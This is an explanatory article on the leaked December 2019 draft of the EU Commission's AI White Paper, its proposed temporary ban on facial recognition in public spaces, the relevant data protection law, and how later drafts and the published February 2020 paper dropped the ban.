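# The leaked draft of the EU's 2020 White Paper on AI and its dropped ban on facial recognition

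## Background: the White Paper and the law on facial recognition in early 2020

In January 2020 journalists obtained a draft of the European Commission's White Paper on artificial intelligence (AI), which Commission officials had written in December 2019. The officials discussed a ban of three to five years on facial recognition in public spaces as one option, but did not favour it. The Commission left this option out of the final White Paper, published on 19 February 2020. How much the removal mattered depends on how much weight such a draft carries inside the Commission and how far EU law already restricted the technology.

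### A White Paper and its drafts

The European Commission is the EU's executive and has a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws. A White Paper comes a step before a formal proposal. EUR-Lex, the EU's official law portal, defines White Papers as documents containing proposals for EU action in a specific area, meant to open a debate with the public, interested groups, the European Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) to reach a political consensus. They are not binding. The Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had the more modest stated purpose of setting out policy options, on which the Commission invited governments, companies, researchers and any other interested party to comment. A ban listed there would have been an idea for discussion, and to become law it would have needed a formal proposal and then the agreement of Parliament and Council.

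A draft White Paper carries even less weight than a published one. The Commission's departments, called directorates-general, write the papers, and the catalogue European Sources Online lists the digital department, DG CNECT (also spelled DG CONNECT), as the author of this one. According to *Von der Leyen's tasks for the new EU Commission* (2019), a briefing from cep, a think tank in Freiburg, the department came under the commissioner for the internal market, while Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president, was to coordinate all commissioners on digital matters. The internal market post went to Thierry Breton, a former head of France Télécom.

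Before the commissioners adopt a text, the department in charge must consult the other departments, a step called interservice consultation. The new president, Ursula von der Leyen, issued the rules for this on 1 December 2019 in *The Working Methods of the European Commission* (European Commission, 2019). A department can open the consultation only after a commissioner and the responsible vice-president have cleared the text and the president has agreed. Every department whose field the text touches must take part. For a paper on cameras, personal data and the police, that would mean at least the departments for justice and for home affairs. According to the European Commission's *Decision-making process in the Commission*, the draft can go to the College, which is the commissioners sitting as one body, only after the lead department has considered the other departments' comments. The commissioners'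 private offices meet beforehand to resolve what issues they can. The College normally decides by consensus, though any member can ask for a vote, and every member must then defend the result.

A draft therefore commits no commissioner. Options are routinely added and dropped before a text reaches the College, but that does not by itself explain why the facial recognition ban was dropped. Outsiders seldom see these changes, because the same working methods bar commissioners and staff from disclosing the content of documents prepared for the College. The public knows about the December draft only because it was leaked.

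### The hundred days

The White Paper was also hurried. In July 2019 von der Leyen, then president-elect, promised in her political guidelines to propose legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI within her first 100 days in office. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a legal analysis of the bill that eventually followed, finds an earlier hint of it in a few "cryptic" sentences that the previous Commission wrote for a leaders' meeting at Sibiu in 2019, but the bill itself cites von der Leyen's pledge as its origin. She succeeded Jean-Claude Juncker on 1 December 2019, a date already given in DataIQ's *European Commission chief plots GDPR-style laws for AI*, so her 100 days ran out on 10 March 2020.

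That is very little time for an EU law. The working methods call for an impact assessment of any initiative likely to have significant economic, social or environmental effects, and for a favourable opinion on that assessment from an internal scrutiny board, in addition to the interservice consultation. Maenpaa (2020), in *#EUinTwo*, a blog post for the consultancy FleishmanHillard, recalled that the timetable had surprised industry, Commission departments and even incoming commissioners. Maenpaa also described how policymakers scaled back the promise from "legislation" to a "legislative initiative", and then to a White Paper for public consultation.

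Signs of this were visible in the autumn. The future commissioners' hearings in Parliament had revealed little about the plan, according to *Von der Leyen Commission's major projects* by the Brussels news agency Agence Europe, which took this to confirm rumours that the initiative would be "relatively hollow". Agence Europe's *Margrethe Vestager wants to put people at heart of her political action* reported that Vestager was promising a European "model" of AI. This was to be an approach, which is easier to deliver quickly than a law, and it was due 100 days after the Commission started work.

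The Commission published the White Paper on day 80, ahead of its deadline, according to Kayser-Bril's *EU Commission publishes white paper on AI regulation 20 days before schedule*. That article, a critical piece for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, added that the promised regulation was missing. The leaked draft dates from December, the new Commission's first month, according to Agence Europe's *Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton give a taste of their plans*. Work on the subject had begun under Juncker, but the two politicians responsible for the file had been in their posts for at most a few weeks when officials wrote the draft. The draft is probably best read as a department's list of options, compiled before anyone senior had chosen among them.

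### Identification and verification

Facial recognition software measures a face in an image and stores the result as a template, in effect a string of numbers. It then compares templates, and the number it compares matters a great deal.

Facial recognition can be used for verification or identification. Verification, also called authentication, checks that a person is who they say they are. An automated airport gate does this by comparing a traveller's face with the one stored in their passport. Identification tries to find out who a person is, for example by comparing the face of everyone who walks through a railway station with every face on a list of wanted people. The European Commission's White Paper made the same distinction, with the airport gate as its example of verification. It used the term remote biometric identification for cases like the station, where a system continuously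 identifies several people at a distance in a public space.

Identification is technically much harder than verification. For verification with clear images, tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have found accuracy as high as 99.97 per cent. In one of the institute's tests on people walking through a sports venue, the leading algorithms' accuracy ranged from 36 to 87 per cent, depending on where the cameras stood. Even a small error rate matters when a system scans many people. If 100,000 people cross the station in a day and the system raises a false alarm for one in a thousand, it will wrongly flag about 100 people to the police, very likely far more than the number of wanted people who passed through.

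The legal difference matters at least as much. The traveller at the gate knows about the comparison and can usually go to a staffed desk instead, while the passer-by in the station may not know about it and can avoid it only by staying out of the station.

### The law in force

No EU law dealt with facial recognition by name in early 2020, but two general laws on personal data covered it, both applicable since May 2018. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governed its use by companies and most public bodies, and the Law Enforcement Directive governed its use by police and criminal justice authorities.

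Article 9 of the GDPR already prohibited the processing of biometric data to uniquely identify a person, so the argument was about the exceptions to that ban. A photograph counts as biometric data in this sense only once software processes the features of the face in a way that allows or confirms the identification of the person shown.

Explicit consent is the best known of the ten exceptions in Article 9. Others cover data that people have manifestly made public themselves, or the protection of someone's life when that person cannot consent. In the White Paper, the European Commission called "substantial public interest" the main ground. An operator relying on it needs an EU or national law that is proportionate, respects the essence of the right to data protection and provides safeguards. Article 9 also lets member states add their own conditions for biometric data.

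A supermarket that wanted to spot known shoplifters at the door, for example, would have to scan every customer, so it would need explicit consent from all of them, including the shoplifters, who would not give it. Without consent, it would need a law permitting the scanning in the public interest, and if its country had no such law, it would struggle to find another exception that fits. Article 9 therefore came fairly close to prohibiting facial recognition by private operators in public places where the state had not passed such a law. On paper, a moratorium would have changed less for them than the headlines suggested, though this does not account for how Article 9 was enforced.

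Article 22 of the GDPR covers a later stage, the decision based on a match. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions here too, but where biometric data are involved they are limited to explicit consent or substantial public interest, with safeguards in either case. The December draft mentioned this right in its passage on facial recognition, as Stolton reported for Euractiv in *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’*. However, if the software only raises an alarm and a guard then looks at the screen and decides whether to stop someone, the decision is not solely automated, provided the guard really does decide. Article 22 also would not stop the scanning of the crowd.

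The Law Enforcement Directive, rather than the GDPR, applies when police process data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Article 10 of the directive permits the processing of biometric data to identify someone only where this is strictly necessary and subject to appropriate safeguards. EU or national law must also authorise the processing, unless it protects someone's life or other vital interests, or concerns data that the person has manifestly made public. Consent is not among these grounds, since few people are free to refuse a police officer.

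These conditions left most of the substance to the member states. A directive takes effect through the national laws that carry it out, and Article 10 refers to a further law that authorises the particular use. The EU had passed no such law for police cameras with facial recognition, so each national parliament could decide whether to pass one and which crimes, places and watchlists it would cover. Germany already wanted automatic facial recognition at 134 railway stations and 14 airports, according to Stolton, and France intended to create a legal framework for adding it to video surveillance.

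A national law allowing facial recognition must also satisfy the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, under which a limit on a right needs a legal basis and has to be proportionate. This test is mostly applied by national courts, case by case and after the fact, and they can disagree about how precise the legal basis has to be. In Britain, still an EU member at the time, the High Court found in September 2019 that the police in South Wales had used live facial recognition lawfully. By early 2020, no other British court had examined the practice. The Court of Appeal overturned the judgment in August 2020 because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras.

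### What put the subject on the agenda in 2019

Two of the cases that drew attention in 2019 concerned schools. The Swedish data protection authority fined a municipality €20,000, Stolton reported, because a school had used facial recognition to register attendance. The school had asked for consent, but the authority rejected this basis, reasoning that pupils depend on their school and cannot choose freely. In October, the French regulator, the CNIL, objected to plans for facial recognition gates at two high schools in Nice and Marseille. It objected mainly on grounds of proportionality, because the schools could control entry by less intrusive means, such as badges, though Stolton summed up its position as a finding that the technology breaches the GDPR's rules on consent. Both cases suggest that the GDPR could be enforced effectively where a regulator chose to act, but neither has any bearing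 on police use.

The idea of new EU rules on AI predated the December draft. In June 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, the Commission's advisory body, recommended that the EU consider whether it needed new regulation to protect people adequately from harm from AI. Its examples included biometric recognition, lethal autonomous weapons and AI systems built on profiles of children. In August an anonymous official told the press that the Commission wanted to limit "the indiscriminate use of facial recognition technology". According to Biometric Update's *European Commission plans new regulations for biometric facial recognition*, the plan was to make operators notify people whenever they used data about their faces, with narrow exceptions, a much milder measure than a ban. The account comes from one unnamed source, but it shows that some in the Commission were considering special rules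 for facial recognition months before anyone wrote the leaked text.

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights followed in November with a paper on facial recognition in law enforcement. The European Commission later cited it in a White Paper note on the rights at stake. The note centres on privacy and data protection but also covers human dignity, discrimination, the position of children, older people and people with disabilities, and the freedoms of expression, association and assembly. Freedom of assembly is a concern specific to public places, because someone who expects a camera to recognise her at a demonstration may decide not to go.

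In the autumn of 2019 The Public Voice, a coalition of civil society groups, called for a moratorium on facial recognition. More than 100 organisations and several hundred experts from over 40 countries supported the call, according to *EU Leaders to Consider Ban on Face Surveillance* (2020), a notice from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington. The coalition addressed the call to data protection officials around the world, not to the Commission in particular. It wanted the halt to last until countries had set legal rules, technical standards and ethical guidelines "before further deployment of this technology occurs", without fixing a number of years.

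## What the leaked draft said about a ban

The December draft ran to 18 pages and discussed the ban in one short passage. The draft was titled "Structure for the White Paper on artificial intelligence – a European approach", and it was closer to an outline than to a finished policy paper. The Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, in *The Regulation of AI*, dated it to mid-December 2019 and warned that the Commission's position might have changed substantially since then. The draft was about a month old when the press obtained it.

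*EU considers temporary ban on facial recognition in public spaces* (Delcker and Smith-Meyer, 2020) broke the story in Politico on the evening of 16 January. Bloomberg also had the draft, and Claims Journal (2020), an insurance trade publication, carried Bloomberg's report the same day. Foo Yun Chee wrote the Reuters story, which other outlets soon picked up. Brasuell (2020) summarised it for the planning site Planetizen in *EU Could Ban Facial Recognition Tech in Public*. By 17 January, Euractiv had published Stolton's report and put the draft itself online. The civil liberties group Statewatch also linked to a copy in *EU mulls five-year ban on facial recognition tech in public areas*. A Commission spokesman declined to comment on leaks, according to *Europe is mulling tough new limits on the use of facial recognition* (Drozdiak, 2020), Fortune's version of the Bloomberg report.

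### The wording of the clause

The leaked draft began with the protection that the GDPR already gives against purely automated decisions, then said that a "future regulatory framework could go further and include a time-limited ban" on facial recognition in public spaces. The ban would apply to "private or public actors" for "a definite period (e.g. 3-5 years)", to allow time to develop a sound method for assessing the technology's impacts and possible measures to manage its risks. Techdirt's *Leaked Document Suggests Possible Facial Recognition Ban In Europe* quotes the passage at length.

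The ban in the leaked draft would have applied to private organisations, such as supermarkets and football clubs, as well as government agencies. The bans that some American cities had passed by then applied only to government agencies.

The leaked draft was much vaguer about which places the ban would cover. A street is clearly a public space, but the clause did not specify whether shopping centres, stadiums and railway stations were too, and those are the places where operators are most likely to want the technology. A school probably is not a public space, in which case the ban would not have applied to the Swedish and French school cases that had drawn attention in 2019.

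The clause also does not separate identification from verification. Read literally, it would have closed even automated passport gates at airports. The officials very likely had identification in mind, since the fears at the time were about cameras that pick people out of a crowd, but a law would have had to state the distinction explicitly.

The draft gave three to five years only as an example ("e.g."), so the ban could have lasted longer. The ban also would not have started immediately, because it was to form part of a future law that the Commission had not yet proposed. The clause contained no freeze for the meantime, so an operator could have installed cameras in 2020 and used them until the law took effect.

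It is also unclear what would happen when the ban ended. The Public Voice coalition had asked for a halt until countries had rules in place. But a ban with a fixed end date expires even if the method for assessing impacts is unfinished, unless legislators extend it. The end date gives opponents of regulation a reason to wait, though it also gives the Commission a deadline.

### How much the security exception would have let through

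The draft provided for exceptions to the ban. *European Strategy on artificial intelligence* (Gasparotti and Harta, 2020), an assessment of the leaked text for the think tank cep, gives research and development and security purposes as examples, so the draft may have allowed others. *AI*, a summary by Eurosmart, a trade association for the digital security industry, adds that the security exception would be subject to a decision by a relevant court, a condition the cep assessment does not mention.

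The ban's effect on the police depends almost entirely on this exception. When police scan faces in a public place, they are nearly always trying to find suspects or prevent crime, so an unconditional exception for security purposes would have let most police use continue. It might have let some private use continue too, because a stadium operator looking for known hooligans can also claim a security purpose. The ban would still have covered shops that scan customers for marketing, and public bodies with no security task. But Article 9 of the GDPR already left private operators little room for facial recognition, so a ban with such a wide exception would have added rather little to existing law.

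The court condition could have changed this. If a judge had to approve each operation, as with a search warrant, the police could have scanned a station for a few days to find a kidnapper. The condition would then have ruled out permanent scanning, which worried critics most. If a court could instead approve a whole camera network for years at a time, the condition would have restrained the police much less. "A decision by a relevant court" sounds more like the warrant, but the phrase is Eurosmart's paraphrase and leaves unclear what the judge would have had to examine.

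### The German stations as a test case

Germany had the most concrete plans that a ban might have stopped. On 3 January 2020, the magazine Der Spiegel reported that the interior minister, Horst Seehofer, planned to introduce automatic facial recognition at 134 railway stations and 14 airports. The government had not confirmed this a week later, though a spokesman said it was planning to amend the Federal Police Act, according to Protothema's *Germany’s plans for automatic facial recognition meet fierce criticism* (2020), a republished Euractiv story. The ministry then received a freedom of information request for the list of sites. In its reply of 22 January, the Bundesministerium des Innern, für Bau und Heimat, in *Gesichtserkennungssysteme an 135 deutschen Bahnhöfen und 14 Flughäfen* (2020), refused on security grounds and added that the Federal Police had classified the information. A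 paper of the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament, describes a step-by-step introduction at especially busy stations and airports.

*Für ein Recht auf Anonymität im öffentlichen Raum* (Kuhle, Thomae and colleagues, 2020), a motion by the liberal opposition party FDP, describes section 32 of the draft police law. The section would have allowed the Federal Police to compare camera footage automatically with biometric data to find people who were wanted for prosecution, under police observation or sought under immigration law.

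The motion also gives results from a trial that began in August 2017 at Berlin's Südkreuz station, where software from three manufacturers looked for volunteers in marked areas. With all three systems combined, the hit rate was about 85 to 91 per cent and the false hit rate 0.34 to 0.67 per cent. At those false hit rates, a system scanning 100,000 people a day would raise 340 to 670 false alarms daily.

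Without a security exception, the ban would have barred the Federal Police from using the system at any of the 148 sites while it lasted. The Bundestag could not have overridden the ban, because EU law takes precedence over national law. Ordinary video surveillance could have continued, since the ban covered only the comparison of faces. A trial with volunteers like the one at Südkreuz might also have been allowed under the exception for research and development.

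A ban with a security exception and no requirement for court approval would have allowed nearly the whole plan. Searching for wanted suspects is a security purpose by any ordinary understanding. The immigration cases are more doubtful. Overstaying a visa does not in itself make someone dangerous, so a lawyer could have argued that the exception did not cover them.

The court condition makes it harder to tell whether the German plan would have been allowed. Judges have already issued arrest warrants for many people wanted for prosecution, and the government might have argued that a warrant was the court decision the exception required. But an arrest warrant permits the arrest of one person and does not cover scanning everyone else in the station. For people under observation or sought under immigration law, there may be no judge's decision. The condition could therefore have blocked the plan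 or allowed most of it, depending on what the court had to approve.

The German plan was dropped for domestic reasons before any EU rule could affect it. The FDP's *Mehr Überwachung führt nicht zu mehr Sicherheit* (2020) reports that Seehofer had taken facial recognition out of the draft police law by 24 January. Kuhle, the party's spokesman on home affairs, attributed the removal to pressure. In a motion a few days later, the party cited the news from Brussels and asked the German government to work in the Council for a temporary Europe-wide moratorium.

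France had not yet passed a law for its own plans. The clause would not have stopped the French parliament from passing one, but the security exception would again have determined whether the police could use their new powers during the ban.

### One of five options, and not a preferred one

The ban was part of the second of five regulatory options. Option 1 was a voluntary label for developers who chose to meet requirements for ethical and trustworthy AI. Option 2 combined rules for public authorities with rules for facial recognition. The draft modelled the rules for public authorities on a Canadian directive on automated decision-making, which includes impact assessments, data quality checks, ways to seek redress and public reporting. Option 3 would set binding requirements for high-risk applications, option 4 would change the laws on product safety and liability, and option 5 would have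 national authorities supervise the whole system.

The ban was possible only under option 2, and even there it was one of two possibilities. The officials also considered specific rules that would have permitted facial recognition in public spaces under conditions.

According to Eurosmart, the officials concluded that option 3, combined with options 4 and 5, was the most promising. Drozdiak likewise reported that the facial recognition provision was not among the three options that officials recommended.

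The preferred combination would still have addressed facial recognition. As Gasparotti and Harta describe option 3, an application would count as high-risk if it belonged to a listed sector, such as healthcare, transport, police or the judiciary, and either could produce legal effects for someone or posed a risk of injury, death or significant material damage. Police cameras that lead to arrests would probably meet both criteria. The police could have kept using them subject to certain requirements, but Gasparotti and Harta complain that the draft doesn't specify these beyond mentioning transparency and accountability.

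Option 3 might not have covered a supermarket scanning for shoplifters, since retail is not among the example sectors in the summaries. Stolton, however, wrote that an application needed to meet only one of the two criteria, in which case the supermarket could have been covered under the second. Eurosmart agrees with Gasparotti and Harta that both criteria had to be met. They are probably right, since the Commission's test in the final White Paper also required both.

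### The officials' case against the ban

In the same passage, the draft White Paper called a ban "a far-reaching measure", in words that Drozdiak quotes, and said it could hold back the development and uptake of facial recognition. According to the extract that Statewatch published, the draft said it was "preferable to focus at this stage on full implementation" of the GDPR.

The first reason follows from the paper's purpose, which was to promote the development and uptake of AI in Europe while respecting European values. Gasparotti and Harta accepted this reason and added that companies from outside the EU already dominated the market for facial recognition. The exception for research and development weakens the point about development, since laboratories could have kept improving their systems. The ban would have delayed uptake, but this is a weak objection because a moratorium is meant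 to do that. The main disagreement is about whether a few years of unregulated use would do more harm than going without the technology for that time. The officials had no agreed method for working that out, and the stated purpose of the ban was to develop one.

The second reason is weaker for police use than for private use. Full implementation of the GDPR would have helped against shops and other private operators, where the law was already strict but weakly enforced. But police work against crime falls under the Law Enforcement Directive, so better enforcement of the GDPR would not have affected the cameras planned for German stations. Drozdiak paraphrases the passage more broadly, as a reference to the EU's existing data protection laws, which would include the directive. Even then, the directive left each member state to decide whether to authorise such cameras.

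"At this stage" kept the idea alive for later. It is still a fairly clear recommendation against a ban for the time being.

### What the headlines made of it

The first headlines were cautious. Politico wrote that the EU "considers" a ban, and Reuters and Euractiv used "mulls". Silicon UK's *EU Proposes Five-Year Ban On Facial Recognition Technology* and TechRadar's *EU calls for five year ban on facial recognition* went further, turning an option that officials had advised against into a demand. The American law firm Nixon Peabody made the same mistake in *EU Commission grapples with regulation of artificial intelligence* (2020), writing that the Commission had "proposed" the ban, although it also mentioned the possible damage to the technology.

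The reports also credited the text to more senior people than the evidence supports. Politico's opening sentence attributed the idea to "European Union leaders", and EPIC, citing Politico on the same day, named von der Leyen and Vestager. The draft shows what officials had written down in December, but not whether either politician supported a ban or had read the passage. The BBC's story, which MyJoyOnline republished, began by saying that the Commission had "revealed" it was considering a ban, as if the Commission had made an announcement.

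Below the headline, articles about the leak often mentioned the reservations about a ban. Samsel (2020), in *European Union Contemplates Banning Facial Recognition For Three To Five Years*, put the words "far-reaching measure" directly under the title. Techdirt, which would have welcomed a ban, called it a long shot and noted that it was part of option 2, while the Commission favoured three others. Stolton also named the favoured options but did not quote the passage in which the officials argued against the ban.

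When the final White Paper came out in February, the London law firm Slaughter and May mentioned both the clause and the officials' doubts about it in *European Commission Unveils Bold European Approach to AI Regulation* (2020). MIT Technology Review still gave the shorter version, reporting only that the leaked draft had "suggested a moratorium" of five years. It judged the published criteria much weaker by comparison.

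## How the ban was removed and what the published text said instead

The next known version of the White Paper is dated 21 January 2020, five days after Politico broke the story, and contains no ban. The press also obtained this version and reported on it on 29 and 30 January. Officials kept rewriting the facial recognition passage until the Commission published the paper on 19 February.

### The January draft

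The 20-page January draft no longer contained the ban. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition*, officials had also removed the special rules for public authorities, and with them all of option 2 from the December draft. They had expanded the part on high-risk applications, which now included specific criteria for remote biometric identification. In a new sentence, they warned against an "overly prescriptive" framework that would burden small companies.

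Officials now wrote that the effects of facial recognition on fundamental rights vary considerably with the purpose, context and scope of its use. According to an extract from Euractiv's report in Cammozzo's *EU seeks ‘clear criteria’ for use of biometric AI on mass scale*, they also admitted that they lacked the information about the use of these systems needed to analyse their implications broadly. This is a little odd, because in December the lack of a method for assessing the technology had been the argument for a moratorium, while in January officials cited a similar lack of knowledge and concluded only that the assessment would depend on the purpose and the safeguards.

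The sentence in the draft that drew most attention said that where biometric data was used for mass surveillance, "there must be clear criteria about which individuals should be ...". Biometric Update's *EU no longer considering facial recognition ban in public spaces* took this as the replacement for the ban. It would have been a weak replacement, because such criteria limit whom a system looks for, but the cameras still have to scan everyone who walks past. The sentence also seems to accept mass surveillance as a legitimate use. The European Commission's published White Paper omits it and mentions mass surveillance as a risk, saying that authorities or others might use AI for this purpose in breach of EU rules.

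Reuters reported that the text could still change because the Commission was still collecting feedback (*European Union drops idea of facial recognition ban in public areas*, The Star, Malaysia). The European Data Protection Supervisor, who advises on EU legislation, was among those the Commission asked. He received the draft on 29 January and sent informal comments (EDPS, 2020). The ban had very probably been removed by then, so the EDPS, who came out in favour of a moratorium that June, would not have been asked to comment on it.

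News that the ban had been dropped spread slowly. On 5 February the Guardian still expected the Commission to announce a temporary ban that month, covering stations, stadiums and shopping centres, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Parliament says it will not use facial recognition technology* (2020).

### Vestager's answer to Parliament

On 27 January, six days after the date on the revised draft, Margrethe Vestager appeared before the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. Stéphane Séjourné, a French liberal, spoke in favour of a moratorium, and Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, spoke against it. Vestager replied that the Commission had not yet decided, Agence Europe reported. She called its approach to sensitive technologies cautious, hoped for a broad discussion and said such technologies could be useful in some areas. According to PYMNTS's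 *Vestager Wants ¨Particularly High¨ AI Standards* (2020), she also saw possible "serious concerns" about data protection and the right to assemble.

Her answer was formally correct, since only the commissioners together can adopt a White Paper and they had not done so. But it left members of Parliament with the impression that the ban was still under consideration, when the working text no longer contained it. She may have been keeping the question open on purpose, or she may not have regarded a departmental draft as final. The second explanation has some support, because she told the same committee that the public sector must meet higher standards of transparency and accountability, the idea behind the rules for public authorities that officials had just deleted.

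### The February draft

The Financial Times saw a further draft in the second week of February. Its report, also published in The Irish Times as *EU backs away from call for blanket ban on facial recognition tech*, describes a draft that was franker about the technology's faults. Officials now wrote that facial recognition was prone to inaccuracy, that people could use it to breach privacy laws and that it could make identity fraud easier. They let each member state decide how and when to permit the technology, and recommended that independent bodies assess each proposed public use.

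The draft left decisions on facial recognition to member states, which The Next Web's *Oh great, the EU has ditched its facial recognition ban* (2020) presented as the main news. This changed very little, because under the Law Enforcement Directive each national parliament could already decide whether to authorise police cameras with facial recognition.

The independent assessment was more of a novelty. Someone outside the police would have had to examine the plan for a particular station or stadium before the cameras were switched on. The published paper instead proposes a "conformity assessment" that high-risk systems would undergo in advance. It could cover the algorithm and the data used to develop it, but it would not cover whether police should use an approved system at a particular airport or demonstration.

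| Version | Temporary ban | Facial recognition in public places |
|---|---|---|
| December draft | An option that officials advised against | Full implementation of existing data protection law preferred |
| January draft | None | "Clear criteria" for whom mass surveillance may identify |
| February draft | None | Member states decide; independent bodies assess each use |
| White Paper, 19 February | None | Always high-risk; a European debate on what, if anything, justifies it |

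### "Let's pause"

Vestager previewed the final wording at a press event on 13 February, a date inferred from Reich's article for the civil liberties group Liberties, *EU Commission Embraces Remote Facial Recognition*. She said the paper would say, "in a very lawyered up language", "let's pause and figure out" whether there were any circumstances in which the EU should authorise remote facial recognition.

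The Commission would pause before legislating, but this was not a moratorium on the use of facial recognition. She also said that the Commission would not propose any EU-level measure for now, and according to The Next Web's *Automated facial recognition breaches GDPR, says EU digital chief* (2020), member states could make their own decisions in the meantime. Police forces therefore did not have to stop using the technology where national law authorised it.

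The same article quotes a stronger remark by Vestager, apparently from the same event, that the "GDPR would say 'don't use it', because you cannot get consent". She was right that nobody can get consent from a whole crowd, but that does not mean the GDPR forbids the use, because consent is only one of several grounds. The White Paper that the European Commission published six days later names substantial public interest under an EU or national law as the main ground.

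Her remark therefore holds for a shop or a football club only where parliament has not passed such a law. It does not apply to police work against crime, which falls under the Law Enforcement Directive and was the main subject of the debate. The Next Web mentioned exceptions, such as the British data regulator's acceptance of police use of facial recognition cameras as strictly necessary for law enforcement, but its headline still said that the technology breaches the GDPR.

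By 19 February the Commission had adopted more careful wording. Its announcement, reproduced on the EU diplomatic service's page *Shaping Europe's digital future* (EEAS, 2020), described remote biometric identification as "generally prohibited" and allowed only in exceptional, justified and proportionate cases with a basis in EU or national law. *Europe aims to take global lead with strategies on AI, data*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports the same point in the Commission's questions and answers and notes that Vestager had made it repeatedly. The argument was clearly useful to a Commission that had just dropped a ban, because it implies that one already exists. It is legally accurate, but member states can write the exceptions to this prohibition themselves. The moratorium would have removed that power for a few years, except where its own exceptions applied.

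### What the White Paper covers

The published text is much more precise than the December clause. It deals with remote biometric identification, which the European Commission defines as continuously identifying several people at a distance in a public space. The definition covers faces, fingerprints, irises and blood vessel patterns. A separate note distinguishes identification from verification, which clearly excludes the automated passport gates that the December wording would have covered.

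The definition also excludes a detective running one photograph of a suspect through a police database, because that does not identify several people continuously. It excludes cameras that guess the mood of passers-by without identifying them, though the EDPS later objected that such systems also raise serious privacy concerns. It is less clear whether the definition covers police who record a crowd and search the footage a week later. The definition also leaves "public space" as vague as it was in December.

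Remote biometric identification would always count as high-risk, whatever the sector. This was stricter than the sector list officials had favoured in December, which might not have covered a supermarket using the technology to look for shoplifters.

High-risk status would bring obligations but not a ban. Developers would have to train systems on sufficiently representative data, so that they do not work worse for women or ethnic minorities, and keep records of how they built them. Systems would also have to meet requirements on accuracy and human oversight, which could mean that an officer has to confirm a match before it has any effect. These requirements would reduce false alarms, but they do not address the complaint that the police should not be scanning crowds at all. If anything, a more accurate system is better suited to surveillance. The White Paper mentions a complete ban on dangerous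 AI only in passing, in describing a German advisory body's proposal for five levels of regulation.

The section headed "Specific requirements for remote biometric identification" contains no new requirements. It summarises existing law and concludes that any use must be justified, proportionate and subject to adequate safeguards. The Commission would then invite Europeans to discuss the "specific circumstances, if any, which might justify such use", along with common safeguards, to address "possible societal concerns" and avoid a patchwork of national rules in the internal market. Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* records that Vestager repeated this formula when she presented the paper on 19 February.

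The phrase "if any" meant that the published text did not rule out a ban. If the debate had found no circumstances that justify the technology, the logical result would have been a permanent ban, which goes further than the three to five years in the leaked draft. However, the published text set no end date for the debate and contained no request to stop using the technology in the meantime. The only deadline was 19 May, for the public consultation on the whole White Paper.

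Officials seem to have been serious about this openness. In September 2020 Kilian Gross, a head of unit in DG CNECT, the department that wrote the paper, told a parliamentary committee that the Commission might still disallow facial recognition in certain cases or areas "or even temporarily". Biometric Update's *European Commission hasn’t completely ruled out biometric facial recognition ban* reports this and his figure that 28 per cent of consultation respondents wanted a ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces.

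### Why officials dropped the ban

The Commission declined to comment when the Financial Times asked about the change, and no official appears to have explained it on the record since. That leaves the drafts, a few anonymous remarks and the timing of events as evidence.

The ban was probably dropped mostly because the officials who wrote the clause had already advised against it. When an outline with five options becomes a policy paper, the obvious ones to cut are those its drafters like least. The rules for public authorities disappeared at the same time, which fits this explanation, since someone reacting only to headlines about facial recognition would have had no reason to touch them. But the voluntary label, option 1 in December, was not among the favoured options either, and it survived into the published paper as a scheme for low-risk applications. Unlike the ban, a label costs little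 and offends hardly anyone.

A person familiar with the December draft told the Financial Times that the Commission's departments had never seriously discussed the ban among themselves. This is plausible because the draft was only a few weeks old when the ban was removed, and the EDPS received the text for comment only after that. If the departments received it for formal consultation at about the same time, their version didn't contain the ban. However, the claim comes from one unnamed source and would suit anyone who wanted the removal to look like less of a retreat. Other people close to the process told the newspaper that the regulation of facial recognition had become a "divisive debate". Both accounts can be true if the departments argued about the technology in general after the ban had been removed.

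The Irish Times quoted another anonymous source as saying that the "security community" was "against the ban because they think it's a good tool". The source did not say who belonged to this community or that it had got the clause removed. Police plans for facial recognition are well documented. Stolton described an EU Council report from November 2019, obtained by The Intercept, on a network of face databases that police across the bloc could search. Austria led the effort, and the Commission was reportedly paying the consultancy Deloitte €700,000 to study whether the existing system for sharing DNA and fingerprints could be extended to faces. Searching a database for one suspect is different from scanning a crowd, but anyone who wants police to run such searches has reason to worry that a ban on scanning crowds might be extended to database searches.

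The security exception in the December clause makes this explanation less convincing. Police forces would have had good reason to oppose the ban only if they expected the exception to be narrow, though they may also have objected to the ban on principle or overlooked the exception.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU Commission Publishes Its White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) instead suggests outside pressure, saying that the removal "follows" the concerns of various stakeholders after the leak. Politico published its story on the evening of Thursday 16 January. On Monday 20 January, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, gave a speech in Brussels (Drozdiak, *A.I. needs to be regulated*, 2020), and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was meeting commissioners. The revised draft is dated Tuesday 21 January, leaving only two full working days between the leak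 and the new version.

Two days is enough time to delete a paragraph but rather short for the other changes in the January draft, which suggests that the revision was under way before the leak. The draft's date does not show when the ban was cut. If the Commission removed it in early January, reactions to the leak cannot have been the cause. If the Commission removed it on 20 January, the cause could be a company, a government, or embarrassment at the headlines.

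The companies also wanted different things. Petitjean writes in *Industry giants make their voices heard* that Pichai supported the idea of a moratorium in a meeting with Vestager and her fellow vice-president Frans Timmermans. Smith opposed a ban. The technology lobby group CCIA wrote to three commissioners on 20 January to argue against any horizontal regulation of AI, meaning one set of rules for all sectors, but the January draft kept a horizontal framework. The American government was also urging Europe that month to avoid aggressive regulation, as The Star noted, though its appeal concerned AI as a whole.

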